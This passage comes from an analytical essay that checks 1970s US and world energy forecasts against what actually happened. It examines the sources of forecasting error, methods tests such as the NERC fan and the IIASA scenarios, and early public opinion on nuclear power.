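| Institute for Energy Analysis | 1976 | 107–133 | 1.03–1.29 | 0.1–1.1 |
| Lovins, soft path | 1976 | 100 | 0.97 | −0.1 |
| CONAES demand panel, lowest | 1976 | 74 | 0.72 | −1.4 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 1.63 | 2.3 |
| Resources for the Future (Schurr), mid-range | 1979 | 120 | 1.17 | 0.7 |
| Ford Foundation (Landsberg) | 1979 | 127 | 1.23 | 1.0 |

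The growth error covers the period from the year of publication to 2000. The Ford figures for 1974 come from Lane's summary of the project's preliminary report.

Later forecasts were not reliably better. Hudson and Jorgenson had 16 more years of data than Landsberg's 1963 team, including the aftermath of the embargo, but their growth error was nearly three times as large. The Institute for Energy Analysis probably deserves the most credit of the forecasters in the table, because it made a projection, whereas Lovins and the Ford staff offered scenarios, and because it expected both the economy and energy demand to grow more slowly than most analysts assumed.

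### From 3.6% a year to 1.1%

The United States used about 76 EJ in 1972, the year Dupree and West published. Their growth rate of 3.6% a year turns that into

$$76 \times 1.036^{28} \approx 76 \times 2.69 \approx 205 \text{ EJ}$$

by 2000, close to the 201 EJ they printed. The rate that actually occurred was

$$\left(\frac{103}{76}\right)^{1/28} - 1 \approx 1.1\%$$

Dupree and West overestimated annual growth in energy use by 2.5 percentage points, which made their forecast of the country's yearly use double the actual figure. They expected yearly use to rise by 125 EJ, more than four times the actual increase of 27 EJ.

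The original forecast was already 13% too high after three years. Lane's review gives its figure for 1975 as 80.3 quads, and the country used 71.1. That year the Interior Department's *United States Energy Through The Year 2000 (Revised)* (Dupree, 1975) lowered the figure for 2000 to 172 EJ to allow for higher prices and new policies. Most of this cut came from the lower starting point. Scaling the original 201 EJ down by the 1975 shortfall gives 178 EJ, so a changed view of later growth removed only about 6 EJ more. (The split is approximate, since the full 1975 total was not yet available.) Reaching 172 EJ from actual 1975 use would still have required growth of 3.4% a year.

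Other forecasters lowered their projections further. Lane sorted the forecasts of 1972–75 into those that assumed historical growth and those that assumed conservation and high oil prices. The historical-growth group averaged 203 EJ for 2000. Most of the conservation group fell between about 127 and 148 EJ, which Lane considered more likely. The Ford Foundation's Zero Energy Growth case, which Lane left out of the conservation group's average, turned out to be the closest to actual use.

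More detailed methods had not prevented overestimates before the embargo. Associated Universities, which ran Brookhaven National Laboratory, divided demand into 27 uses and adjusted each for possible saturation, but it ignored the effect of high energy costs and forecast 187 EJ. Even a case with slow population and economic growth, which the Environmental Protection Agency published in November 1973, came to 167 EJ.

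### Why energy use stopped following output

The amount of energy used per dollar of national output is called energy intensity, and by definition

$$\text{energy use} = \text{GDP} \times \text{energy intensity}$$

so the growth rate of energy use is roughly the growth rate of GDP plus that of intensity. Anyone who assumed that energy and output would keep rising together was assuming that intensity would stay constant.

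Energy intensity, the amount of energy used per unit of GDP, fell by about 2% a year. Joskow reports that GDP grew by about 3.2% a year after the late 1970s, while energy use grew by only 1.1%. If intensity had stayed at its 1976 level, the country would have used about 168 EJ in 2000, the same amount Hudson and Jorgenson forecast.

Slower economic growth explains part of the error in the older forecasts. The National Petroleum Council, an industry group that advised the government, assumed in 1972 that output would grow by 4.2% a year and energy use by nearly as much. Output actually grew by 3.2% a year and energy use by 1.1%, so the council overestimated energy growth by about 3 points. Slower economic growth accounts for 1 point of that error, and lower energy use per unit of output accounts for the other 2. This split is rough because the council's growth rate ran to 1985. Slower growth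 doesn't explain the error in the two 1979 studies, because GDP grew about as fast as they assumed and the population grew faster than Schurr's team assumed.

Joskow attributes the fall in energy intensity to prices, efficiency and a changing industrial mix, but doesn't formally estimate how much each contributed. The change in industrial mix is the easiest to quantify. Manufacturing shrank from 22.5% of GDP in 1978 to 15.8% in 2000. Within manufacturing, the share of some of the most energy-intensive industries (metals, paper, wood products, and stone, clay and glass) fell from 26% in 1980 to 18%. Multiplied together, these shares imply that those industries fell from about 6% of the economy to 3%.

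The best evidence that high prices reduced energy intensity is the timing. Intensity fell fastest between 1978 and 1985, when energy was expensive, and more slowly after prices dropped. But it kept falling, even though real energy prices in 2000 were about the same as in 1979. Presumably, improvements made when energy was expensive, such as home insulation, stayed in place after prices fell.

Government standards seem to have mattered too. Schurr's team expected the energy used to heat homes to fall by 10%. It fell by about 23%, even though energy was cheaper than they had assumed and there were more people to keep warm. Joskow thinks appliance standards, efficiency labels and building codes probably explain the larger drop.

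Any exact division among these causes would depend partly on how analysts classify savings. If a factory owner buys a more efficient boiler because oil is expensive, an analyst could attribute the saving to either higher prices or improved efficiency.

### The two studies of 1979

Joskow, writing for a collection in honor of Schurr and Landsberg, concludes that their studies "have stood the test of time quite well". This is fair for total energy use, where the forecasts were only 15–20% too high after more than 20 years. The forecasts of the increase in energy use were much less accurate, at 60–80% too high. Schurr's team also gave bounds of 106 and 148 EJ, and actual use was just below the lower one.

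The total for Schurr's study was also better than its parts. These are Joskow's figures, converted from quads:

| Sector | Forecast for 2000, EJ | Actual, EJ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 23.2 | 21.6 | +1.6 |
| Commercial | 23.0 | 18.1 | +4.9 |
| Industrial | 50.0 | 34.4 | +15.6 |
| Transportation | 16.5 | 28.2 | −11.7 |
| Other | 7.4 | 2.1 | +5.3 |
| Total | 120 | 104 | +16 |

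The forecast for industry was 45% too high, and the forecast for transportation was 42% too low. The absolute errors for the sectors add up to 39 EJ, about two and a half times the error in the total.

Schurr's team assumed that manufacturing would grow 20% faster than the economy, but it grew more slowly. They expected Americans to drive 38% more miles in 2000 than in 1976, but the actual increase was about 150%. They also assumed that every car would meet the federal standard of 27.5 miles per gallon. Cars averaged 22, and many buyers switched to sport utility vehicles, which fell under a looser standard for light trucks. The team had noticed this loophole but did not include it in the forecast. Some of the gap between forecast and actual energy use in transportation is an accounting difference, since the team's figure for 1976 was already about 3.6 EJ below the government's.

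Landsberg's group worked from the top down, assuming GDP growth of 3% a year, real energy prices nearly 50% higher by 2000, and a fall of about a third in energy use per unit of GDP. Real prices ended up where they began, so the forecast looks better than the reasoning behind it. If, for illustration, a 1% rise in price eventually cuts energy use by 0.5%, prices 50% higher would cut it by 18%. With flat prices, the same method would then have forecast about 155 EJ instead of 127 EJ.

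### Electricity's share and its ceiling

Starr projected that power stations would take 50% of US primary energy in 2000. The actual share was 33% according to Craig and colleagues, or 39% according to Joskow, whose figure counts all the primary energy that went into producing electricity. Starr's projection was therefore 11 to 17 percentage points too high.

Starr's article did not account for the fact that power stations cannot use more than 100% of a country's primary energy, and the popular growth rates of the period also implied that they eventually would. Power stations took about 28% of US primary energy in 1975. If electricity use had kept growing by 7% a year and total energy use by 3.6%, with no improvement in power station efficiency, that share would have reached 100% by about 2014. A planner making a 25-year forecast could have assumed both growth rates without noticing the conflict.

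Still, accounting for the 100% ceiling would have corrected only a small part of the error in the forecast for 2000. Starting from the 1976 share of 29%, exponential growth at Starr's 2.6% a year reaches 53% in 2000. An S-shaped curve that starts at the same growth rate and levels off toward 100% reaches 49%.

It was more useful to ask which uses of energy could still switch to electricity. Transportation took about a quarter of US energy in 1975, almost none of it as electricity, so electricity's share would realistically stay well below 100% unless drivers switched to electric cars. Some planners apparently expected them to, since Lovins's summary of where official policy was heading includes about 15 million electric cars by 2000. Schurr's team expected electricity's share to reach 40%, almost exactly what Joskow found.

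### When the total comes out right

Landsberg's 1963 forecast shows that a wrong model can still look right 17 years later, because its errors cancelled in 1980. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* puts energy use in 1960 at about 48 EJ. Steady growth of about 2.75% a year from that level would reach 82 EJ in 1980 and the forecast level in 2000. Actual use was also about 82 EJ in 1980, but it had grown 4% a year until 1972 and less than 1% a year afterwards. Someone checking the forecast in 1980 would have had no warning of the error to come. Looking back in 1985, Landsberg made no great claims for the forecast and wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

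The Ford Foundation's Zero Energy Growth scenario was within 3% of actual U.S. energy use in 2000 but about 15% too high for 1990, when it projected 100 EJ and the country used 87. The scenario had energy use leveling off in the 1990s, while actual use kept rising and happened to reach about the projected level by 2000.

Lovins's soft path is the hardest case to judge because he was right about an important part of the argument. Most official projections in 1976 put energy demand in 2000 at 137 to 179 EJ. Lovins sketched about 100 EJ, with a gradual decline after that. He thought that "technical fixes" such as insulation, better furnaces and engines, and generating electricity from factories' steam could double energy efficiency by about the turn of the century, with little or no change in how people lived. His case rested largely on capital costs. He estimated that supplying the equivalent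 of one more barrel of oil a day from new nuclear plants would require investing $200,000 to $300,000, while saving the same amount would generally cost less than $8,000.

Efficiency improved a great deal, though by less than Lovins hoped. Joskow reports a 36% fall in energy intensity, which means each unit of energy supported about 56% more output in 2000 than in the late 1970s. Lovins used a slightly different measure, and part of the gain came from the shrinking of heavy industry.

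The forecast of the fuel mix was much less accurate. According to Craig and colleagues, the soft path had renewable sources supplying 26% of US energy in 2000 and nuclear power none, but the actual share of renewables was 7%. Even that figure may make the scenario look more accurate than it was, because most of the 7% was hydroelectricity and wood. Joskow puts renewable energy without conventional hydroelectricity at about 3%, mostly wood for heating, and solar and wind together at 0.1%.

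Craig and colleagues mistakenly give nuclear power's actual share as 22%, and their percentages for actual supply add up to 114. Reactors supplied about 8% of primary energy, and the 22% is close to their share of electricity. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy Perspectives 1949–2011* shows the same relationship for 2011, when reactors supplied 19% of electricity and 8% of primary energy. With the corrected share, the error was about 8 percentage points for nuclear power and at least 19 for renewables.

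The Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI), which Lovins co-founded, still presents his forecast of total energy use as a success. RMI (2012) describes US energy savings as closely matching the 1976 graph. In an earlier retrospective, RMI blamed the slow growth of renewables on federal hostility, including research budget cuts of more than 90%, and said this had delayed them by a decade. This defense is reasonable as far as it goes, because Lovins had made his forecast of their growth conditional on "aggressive support". Joskow, however, describes a "plethora of federal policies" for alternative energy over the same period that achieved little.

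Under either account, the total is not evidence for the model. If the government withheld the support that the soft path required, the country reached 103 EJ by another route, burning mostly coal, oil and gas. If the government provided that support, Lovins was wrong about what the technologies could do by 2000.

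## Tests of forecasting methods on the same data

Comparing published forecasts with outcomes can't show which forecasting method works best, because the forecasters started in different years, measured different things and had different luck. Researchers have tried to get around this by holding something constant. Some used the data that forecasters had at the time to build a simple forecast for comparison. Others compared many utilities over the same decade, or reran an old model with one input changed.

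### The utilities' ten-year forecasts

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), through which utilities coordinate their systems, began publishing a ten-year forecast of electricity demand in 1974 and updated it every year. The growth rates below come from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, by the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

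| Year of forecast | Projected growth per year | Equivalent increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 66% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 58% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 48% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 34% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 24% |

Demand grew by about 3% a year in the 1980s, or 34% over ten years. At that rate, a utility that built for the 1977 forecast would have prepared for about 30% more demand than it got.

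The utilities cut their forecast of demand growth eight years in a row. They kept it at 2.2% in 1986, lowered it to 1.9% by 1989, and raised it for the first time, to 2.0%, in 1990. By then, according to NREL, demand had been growing faster than they forecast.

Like the IAEA's revisions for 2000, these were all cuts. If cuts and increases were equally likely each year, the chance of eight straight cuts would be 1 in 256. That calculation is a little unfair to the utilities, because the period included a second oil shock and a deep recession, and each could have justified a new cut. The run of cuts is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone could have done better in 1977.

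### What a simple benchmark would have forecast

The economists Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck tried to find out whether anyone could have. They called the series the "NERC fan", because on a graph each year's forecast line rises less steeply than the one before and the lines spread out like a fan. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, returned to the question with several more years of data. A benchmark test of this kind works as follows:

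1. Choose one of the published forecasts and set aside all data that came out after it.
2. Fit a simple, well-established model to the remaining data.
3. Use that model to project demand over the same ten years.
4. Compare both forecasts with what happened.

If the simple model does much better than the forecasters did, they could have avoided part of their error with the tools they had. If it does just as badly, the data available at the time probably contained no usable warning.

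A rough version of the test, using historical growth rates, shows how much depends on step 2. A planner in 1977 who averaged growth over the previous ten years, six of them at about 7% and four at 2–3%, would have forecast between 5 and 6%, about what the utilities did. A planner who used only the years since the embargo would have forecast close to 3%, which was about right. Both would have extrapolated a trend from the same data, and they would have disagreed only about whether 1973 was a lasting break or a temporary interruption. Either view was reasonable, since they had only three or four years of evidence, including a recession.

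Extending the recent trend did not always give a better forecast than the utilities made. Electricity use grew by 2.0% a year between 1973 and 1983, so extending that trend in 1983 would have given a forecast of 2.0%. The utilities forecast 2.8%, which was closer to the growth that followed.

Nelson and colleagues describe their answers as partial. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical report for the utilities' research institute on the forecasts of 1974–1983, attributes the optimism to an economic slowdown that the utilities did not anticipate and to electricity prices. Either prices stayed high for longer than forecasters expected or forecasters underestimated how strongly customers would respond, and the report leaves open which. How much of the error was avoidable depends largely on which explanation is right. Nobody could have been sure in 1975 that prices would stay high, but a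 better demand model might have captured the customers' response. The evidence therefore doesn't support a single figure for the avoidable share.

Some of the bias may also have been deliberate. Nelson and colleagues recommend decision analysis, which treats the choice of how much to build separately from the forecast of demand. In a simple textbook case, a planner who loses *s* for each unit of shortage and *e* for each unit of excess should build enough to cover demand with probability

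$$\frac{s}{s+e}$$

A utility that considers shortages three times as costly as surpluses should build for a level that it expects demand to exceed only 25% of the time. If utilities published that level as their forecast, it would usually prove too high. But this caution would keep forecasts above expected demand by a fairly steady margin, so it can't easily explain why utilities cut their forecasts every year.

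### Econometric models against extrapolation

William Huss compared the accuracy of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982. Craig and colleagues quote his conclusion that in every sector econometric techniques "fail to outperform trend extrapolation/judgmental techniques". Econometric models should have had an advantage over trend lines because they can account for prices, which were the main change of the 1970s.

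The data available before 1973 help explain this. Suppose that an analyst estimates

$$g = a\,y + b\,p$$

where *g* is growth in electricity use, *y* is growth in national income, *p* is the growth rate of electricity prices, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly customers respond to each. Before 1973 electricity use grew by about 7% a year, income by about 4%, and real prices fell by 3.8%. An analyst could explain the 7% with *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.79, or just as well with *a* = 1.4 and *b* = −0.37. Because income rose steadily while prices fell steadily, the data could hardly distinguish between the two.

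The two versions give very different forecasts once prices start rising. If income grows by 3% a year and prices by 2%, electricity use grows by 1.4% a year in the price-sensitive version and by 3.5% in the other. (These numbers are illustrative, and real models had more variables.) An analyst who knew future prices exactly could still have been wrong by about 2 percentage points a year by using the wrong version.

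Huss's dissertation at Ohio State University, *Load forecasting for electric utilities*, reports better results for some of the other methods. End-use models did particularly well for homes, and surveys of customers worked well for short-term forecasts of industrial demand. Huss also applied five time-series techniques, which project a series from its own past, to historical sales data. A combination of techniques was the most accurate overall across forecast dates and horizons. The utilities' own forecasts did extremely well against these techniques two years ahead, but got worse as the horizon lengthened. Utilities presumably knew which factories and housing developments were about to open, but knew less about those that would open more than a few years later.

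Huss also asked utility analysts, senior managers and regulators how they chose or judged a forecast. All three groups ranked the same criteria highest: whether the forecast made sense, whether data were available, and how the model had performed before. Checking whether a forecast makes sense catches blunders but also favors what people already believe. In 1974, a forecast of 2% growth would not have made sense to many people in the industry.

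These comparisons have a selection problem because utilities chose their own methods. According to GAO's *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting* (1983), many small utilities relied on trends, while large ones used more complex techniques such as econometric models. If large utilities also had customers whose demand was harder to predict, their models would look worse than they were. Huss's time-series tests avoid part of this problem because he applied those techniques himself.

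Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2018) examined long-term forecasts that 12 utilities in the western United States made in the mid-2000s, and found that forecasts made with more complex methods were only slightly more accurate. Most of the utilities had overestimated growth in both total consumption and peak demand, and an important reason was that they had assumed too much economic growth. Forecasters in the 2000s made this mistake about the economy even though they had far better data and computers than forecasters in the 1970s, who had made a similar one.

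### Core assumptions and assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher studied expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transportation and technology over a fifty-year period. He concluded that accuracy depends most on the core assumptions, and that a method mainly works out what follows from them. Most sensible methods will do if the assumptions are right, but a better method seldom makes up for wrong ones.

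Ascher also found that forecasters often kept core assumptions after newer data had undermined them, which he called assumption drag. The Interior Department's 1975 revision, which still had energy use growing by 3.4% a year, looks like an example. The NERC series also fits, although it is hard to separate drag from reasonable caution, because a forecaster who abandons a long trend after every bad year will often be wrong too.

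His evidence has an advantage over Huss's because it covers many fields and several decades, so a single event like the oil embargo can't have produced the whole pattern. But he studied forecasts that other people had made for their own purposes, and those who chose better assumptions may also have been better forecasters in other ways.

Rerunning an old model is a more direct way to separate the assumptions from the rest. Let *f* be the model, *x̂* the inputs its authors assumed, *x* the inputs that actually occurred, and *y* the outcome. Then

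$$f(\hat{x}) - y = \underbrace{[f(\hat{x}) - f(x)]}_{\text{input error}} + \underbrace{[f(x) - y]}_{\text{model error}}$$

An analyst can measure model error directly by running the old model with the true inputs. Alan Sanstad and colleagues instead looked for the prices that would make 1980 models produce the correct result for 2000.

A simple calculation shows why the prices they needed were several times the real ones. Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast was 1.63 times actual energy use. If a 1% rise in price eventually cuts energy use by 0.5%, removing the excess through prices alone would require prices about 2.7 times as high. If the cut is only 0.3%, it would require prices about five times as high.

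So these models had the wrong structure as well as the wrong inputs. Sanstad and colleagues blamed the treatment of technology, which is plausible, but such models also largely left out appliance standards and the decline of heavy industry, which would have had a similar effect. The reruns can show that something was missing, but not what it was. In Ascher's terms, the belief that technology would keep responding to prices as it had in the past was a core assumption, which the modelers had built into the equations.

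### A world energy model and a hand calculator

If a method mainly works out what follows from its assumptions, someone who has only the assumptions should be able to reproduce the results. Bill Keepin did this with the most ambitious energy study of the period, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981). Wolf Häfele led the study at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research center near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War. The study took seven years, about 225 person-years of work and $6.5 million. Its high and low scenarios described energy supply and demand in seven world regions up to 2030.

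The team used one model to estimate demand and another, called MESSAGE, to find the cheapest way of meeting it. MESSAGE was a linear program, a standard technique for finding the lowest-cost combination of options within fixed limits. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, ignored the equations and worked from the inputs. For electricity in the region that included Western Europe and Japan, he proceeded roughly like this:

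1. He took the demand for electricity from IIASA's own results.
2. He ranked the sources by IIASA's assumed cost per kilowatt-year: $85 for hydroelectricity, $136 for ordinary reactors, $143 for breeder reactors (which produce more fuel than they use) and $152–154 for coal.
3. Starting with the cheapest, he let each source grow as fast as IIASA's limits allowed, until together they met demand.
4. He plotted the result next to the published scenario.

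In the high scenario, the two were identical up to 2010. In the low scenario they agreed for 35 years. Keepin got similar matches for oil, coal and gas, using nothing more than a hand calculator. IIASA set most of its limits on new power stations with the equation

$$y_t = \gamma\,y_{t-1} + g$$

where *y* is the capacity added in each period, *g* is the amount added at the start, and γ is a growth factor greater than 1. This produces exponential growth, so the rapid rise of breeder reactors in the published graphs was largely a curve that the team had chosen beforehand. Keepin's exercise covers only the supply side, however, because he took demand as given.

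He also showed that small changes in cost could greatly change the results. In the high scenario for the same region, cheap uranium runs out in 2005 and the cost of electricity from ordinary reactors jumps from $136 to $146. Breeders, at $143, are then 2% cheaper, which is enough for MESSAGE to add them as fast as the limits permit. If breeders cost 2.5% more, ordinary reactors would be cheaper. An error of that size was quite possible, since by 1982 the real cost of electricity from both coal and nuclear plants had more than doubled from the values IIASA assumed. In the low scenario for Latin America, Keepin calculated that breeders would never appear if cheap uranium made up 8.7% of the total supply instead of 1.6%.

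The IIASA team had nevertheless described several of its conclusions as robust. One implied that the world would have to build a nuclear plant every few days for 50 years. Keepin called the supply projections opinion rather than credible scientific analysis. He published a fuller version of his critique, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, in the journal Policy Sciences in 1984, alongside an article by Brian Wynne on the study's institutional setting.

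Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. The team had used them to keep a very large set of numbers consistent across seven regions, not to forecast. They said that choosing the inputs was the hard part, and that the solution to a linear program looks obvious once somebody has found it. They already knew that such models switch completely from one option to another over a tiny difference in cost, but argued that they had a better reason to include breeders, since uranium would not last much beyond 2020 or 2030 in ordinary reactors.

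Häfele and Rogner also checked one of Keepin's examples and found a mistake. Keepin had written that in North America's low scenario, nuclear power would disappear by 2030 if it cost 16% more and the limit on coal mining were 7% higher. Häfele and Rogner put those changes into MESSAGE, which took about five minutes, and nuclear power did not disappear. They found that Keepin had calculated the 7% from cumulative totals, and that by 2030 his version needed a coal limit almost 40% higher.

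But their rerun also supports part of Keepin's criticism, that the result was fragile. Contrary to his claim, nuclear power did not vanish, but its average output in 2030 fell by two-thirds, from 491 to 160 GW, after changes that were small compared with the uncertainty about costs 50 years ahead.

The claim that the scenarios were not forecasts is also open to question. Schrattenholzer, a former member of the team, recalls in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993) that its members gave a 50% chance that world energy demand would stay between the high and low scenarios. This makes the scenarios partly testable.

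Schrattenholzer compared the IIASA scenarios with actual energy use up to 1990 and with a 1992 poll of energy analysts. The low scenario did well on total energy, but the high one was much too high. The low scenario's nuclear figures were reasonable for the 1980s, but its figures for 2020 were at least three times the poll's median. He writes that the team extended the growth of the 1970s too readily, even though another IIASA model had suggested that nuclear power was growing unusually fast. Some critics of the scenarios did worse on total energy. Goldemberg and colleagues published a base case in which the world would use 7.9 billion tonnes of oil equivalent in 2020, less than the 8.3 billion it was already using in 1990.

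The dispute still comes up in arguments about energy models. *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* (Lo Piano, Lőrincz et al., 2024, published online in November 2023) uses IIASA's study as an example of how a model can make some policy options look more certain than they are and close off others. It recommends sensitivity auditing, which examines a model's assumptions as well as its response to different numbers. It also discusses NUSAP, a system in which analysts record each number's spread and its "pedigree", the quality of the evidence behind it. A 2% cost advantage for breeder reactors 25 years ahead would have had a poor pedigree. These checks might have stopped the team from calling its conclusions robust, but they would not have shown what breeders would cost.

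### Ranges that were too narrow and panels that were too hopeful

Forecasters who gave a range usually made it too narrow. Craig and colleagues conclude that they systematically underestimated their uncertainty, and the forecasts covered so far bear this out. They include 15 official or academic ranges that can be checked against an outcome:

- eight from the AEC in 1974, for the world and the United States at four dates
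- two from ERDA in 1975
- three from the IAEA, published in 1980 and 1996
- the 1979 bounds from Schurr's team at Resources for the Future
- the Institute for Energy Analysis's range of 1976

In all 15 cases, the outcome fell below the forecast range. This is less damning than it sounds, because the same slowdown in demand and the same trouble with reactors affected most of the forecasts, and because few of the ranges came with a stated probability. Even so, 15 misses out of 15 are hard to reconcile with any sensible reading of the ranges.

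Alexander Shlyakhter, Daniel Kammen and colleagues studied the problem more formally in 1994, using the US government's energy projections. They divided each error by the uncertainty implied by the stated range and looked at how often large values occurred. If errors were normally distributed, only about 0.3% of outcomes should be more than three standard deviations away, but misses that large were much more common. Shlyakhter and his colleagues proposed treating the stated uncertainty as itself uncertain, which makes extreme outcomes more likely. A forecaster can use past errors to estimate roughly how much to widen a range this way, provided that future surprises resemble past ones.

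Evidence on the accuracy of Delphi studies is thinner. For *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling (1977) asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned, and Kreling came to doubt the value of the original study. One follow-up after eight years, with the participants acting as judges, can't establish how well the technique works in general, but it suggests that experts can complete the procedure and still share a bias.

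Many Delphi forecasts are also hard to score. For instance, whether Gordon and Helmer's panel was right about reliable weather forecasts depends on what counts as reliable.

### Method or assumption?

Some US energy forecasts for 2000 allow a rough comparison between the effects of method and assumptions. Before the embargo, Dupree and West extended a single trend and Associated Universities analyzed 27 separate uses of energy, but their forecasts were only 14 EJ apart. The Ford Foundation's staff, working within one project, varied their assumptions about growth and policy and got scenarios 89 EJ apart. This is only one comparison of each kind, and the Ford staff meant their scenarios to differ, but the result is consistent with Ascher's conclusion.

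None of the tests can show exactly how much of the error came from core assumptions. Huss compared methods whose users mostly shared the same expectations about the economy, so an error common to all the methods would not appear as a difference between them. Benchmark tests can reveal a common error only if the benchmark doesn't have the same error. Reruns separate errors in the inputs from errors in the equations, but modelers also build assumptions into their equations.

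Passing such tests is also weak evidence that a method will work next time, as Landsberg's 1963 forecast showed. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, points out that checking whether a model reproduces the past doesn't help much either, because modelers usually choose the parameters to fit that past. Agreement among models is not a sign of reliability when the modelers share data and outlooks.

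Hundreds of utilities forecast demand in the 1970s, but they all faced the same oil shocks, recessions and rising power station costs. Researchers would need many separate breaks in trend to learn which methods cope with them best, and the US electricity record from this period contains only one large break.

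## What experts expected of the public, and what surveys and votes showed

Nearly all later accounts of why nuclear power fell short of 1970s forecasts mention public opposition, but the forecasting models had no variable for it. Modelers could guess how demand would respond to a price rise, but they had no similar way to guess how many people would object to a reactor or how long opponents could delay it.

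### A forecast that nobody seems to have made

Nobody in the 1970s seems to have published a forecast that put a number on opposition for a given future year, such as the share of the public that would be against new plants. Gordon and Helmer's Delphi panels had considered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space and war. In *Energy Policy and Public Acceptance*, Curry, Greene and Lindell (1977) reviewed the research for the Battelle institute and sorted it into surveys of attitudes at the time and case studies of past disputes. They complained that neither group of researchers used the other's results.

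The closest thing to a forecast in Curry and colleagues' review is an AEC report on public acceptance, which ranked issues by how much they worried people. The design, location and operation of power plants ranked highest, with waste slightly lower, then mining and transport, and power lines last. Curry and colleagues thought the report comprehensive but biased. The ranking doesn't show how many people would act on their worries, but it held up fairly well, since later polling also found that reactor safety mattered more than waste to people's views of a nearby plant.

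Goodman and Krymm treated public opposition as a caveat to the capacity forecasts, one of the constraints they thought nobody could yet quantify. In their reference case, they allowed for it only as far as national planners had. In their maximum case, they assumed that opposition would not limit capacity, and they expected France and Japan to come close to meeting that assumption.

In the mid-1970s Alvin Weinberg called public acceptance "the most serious question now facing nuclear energy", according to *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, in the magazine Resources. Supporters of nuclear power then outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Harris poll. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, by the sociologist Rosa, quotes Weinberg's admission that public acceptance was a question "we missed rather badly in the very early days". But even Weinberg seems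 not to have quantified his concern in a way that forecasters could use.

### Would information win people over?

Many engineers expected the public to accept nuclear power once it understood the facts. Otway, Maurer and Thomas (1978), in *Nuclear power*, described technologists as surprised by the strong opposition to technical arguments they found persuasive, and argued that the engineers relied on an oversimplified theory of how people form attitudes. When the researchers applied their own model to attitudes toward nuclear power, they found that technical and environmental questions played a fairly minor part. If they were right, better information about reactor safety would change few minds.

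By 1976 the IAEA was studying the subject in a joint research project with IIASA, whose staff included a psychiatrist. *A Psychological Perspective of the Nuclear Energy Controversy* (Pahner, 1976) came out of that project. But none of this work gave forecasters a figure to put into a model.

Some evidence supported the engineers' view. In a Harris survey that Curry and colleagues describe, an average of 35% of people living near three nuclear plants called them very safe, compared with 26% of people nationwide. Familiarity may have reassured the neighbors, but utilities may also have chosen places where people were already receptive to nuclear plants, and badly frightened residents could move away.

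Other evidence seems to contradict Otway and colleagues. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981) screened about 230 surveys for *Nuclear Power and the Public* and report a regression on one of them. Concern about reactor safety was three to four times as important as concern about waste in explaining whether people would accept a plant within five miles. The belief that the country needed nuclear power to free itself from Arab oil was almost as important as concern about safety. These are technical and economic questions. But people who dislike nuclear power for other reasons may conclude that reactors are unsafe, and a regression on a single survey can't show which came first.

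### The Reactor Safety Study

The engineers' most impressive piece of information was the Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, published it in October 1975. Rasmussen's team estimated the risk in roughly four steps:

1. List the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe.
2. Draw an event tree for each one, with a branch for every safety system that might work or fail.
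3. Estimate how often each system fails by working backward, in a fault tree, through the faults that could disable it.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each branch and estimate how many people the resulting release of radiation would harm.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, they would happen together once in 100,000 years. But if whatever breaks the pipe also tends to damage the cooling system, so that the cooling fails one time in 10, the accident becomes ten times as likely. Much of the argument over the study was about failures like these, which share a cause.

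The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, and expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. In the summary, they compared the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people with the chance that a meteorite would kill that many.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticized how the team had used it. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but they were sure that the team, like the energy forecasters, had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also found the study hard to follow and its summary misleading. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

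Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

American power reactors had by then run for very roughly 450 reactor-years. On the study's central estimate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was

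$$1 - e^{-450/20000} \approx 2\%$$

and on its upper bound about 13%. The accident was therefore evidence that the central estimate was too low, though a single event can't settle the matter, and a partial melt is not quite what the team had estimated. The accident did refute the popular impression that a meltdown was too unlikely to worry about. It did not refute the estimates of harm, since a melt with no immediate deaths was what the team expected in most cases. Rasmussen's team had also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and the accident bore this out.

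### What the polls found

The polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans, "Do you favor or oppose the construction of more nuclear power plants?" Harris asked almost the same question about plants "in the United States". In a third series, several firms asked respondents whether, if a new power plant had to be built in their area, a nuclear one would be "all right" with them. Gallup asked about a nuclear plant within five miles. The figures come from Rankin and colleagues.

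| Question | Date | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plants (Cambridge) | Average, 1975 to March 1979 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
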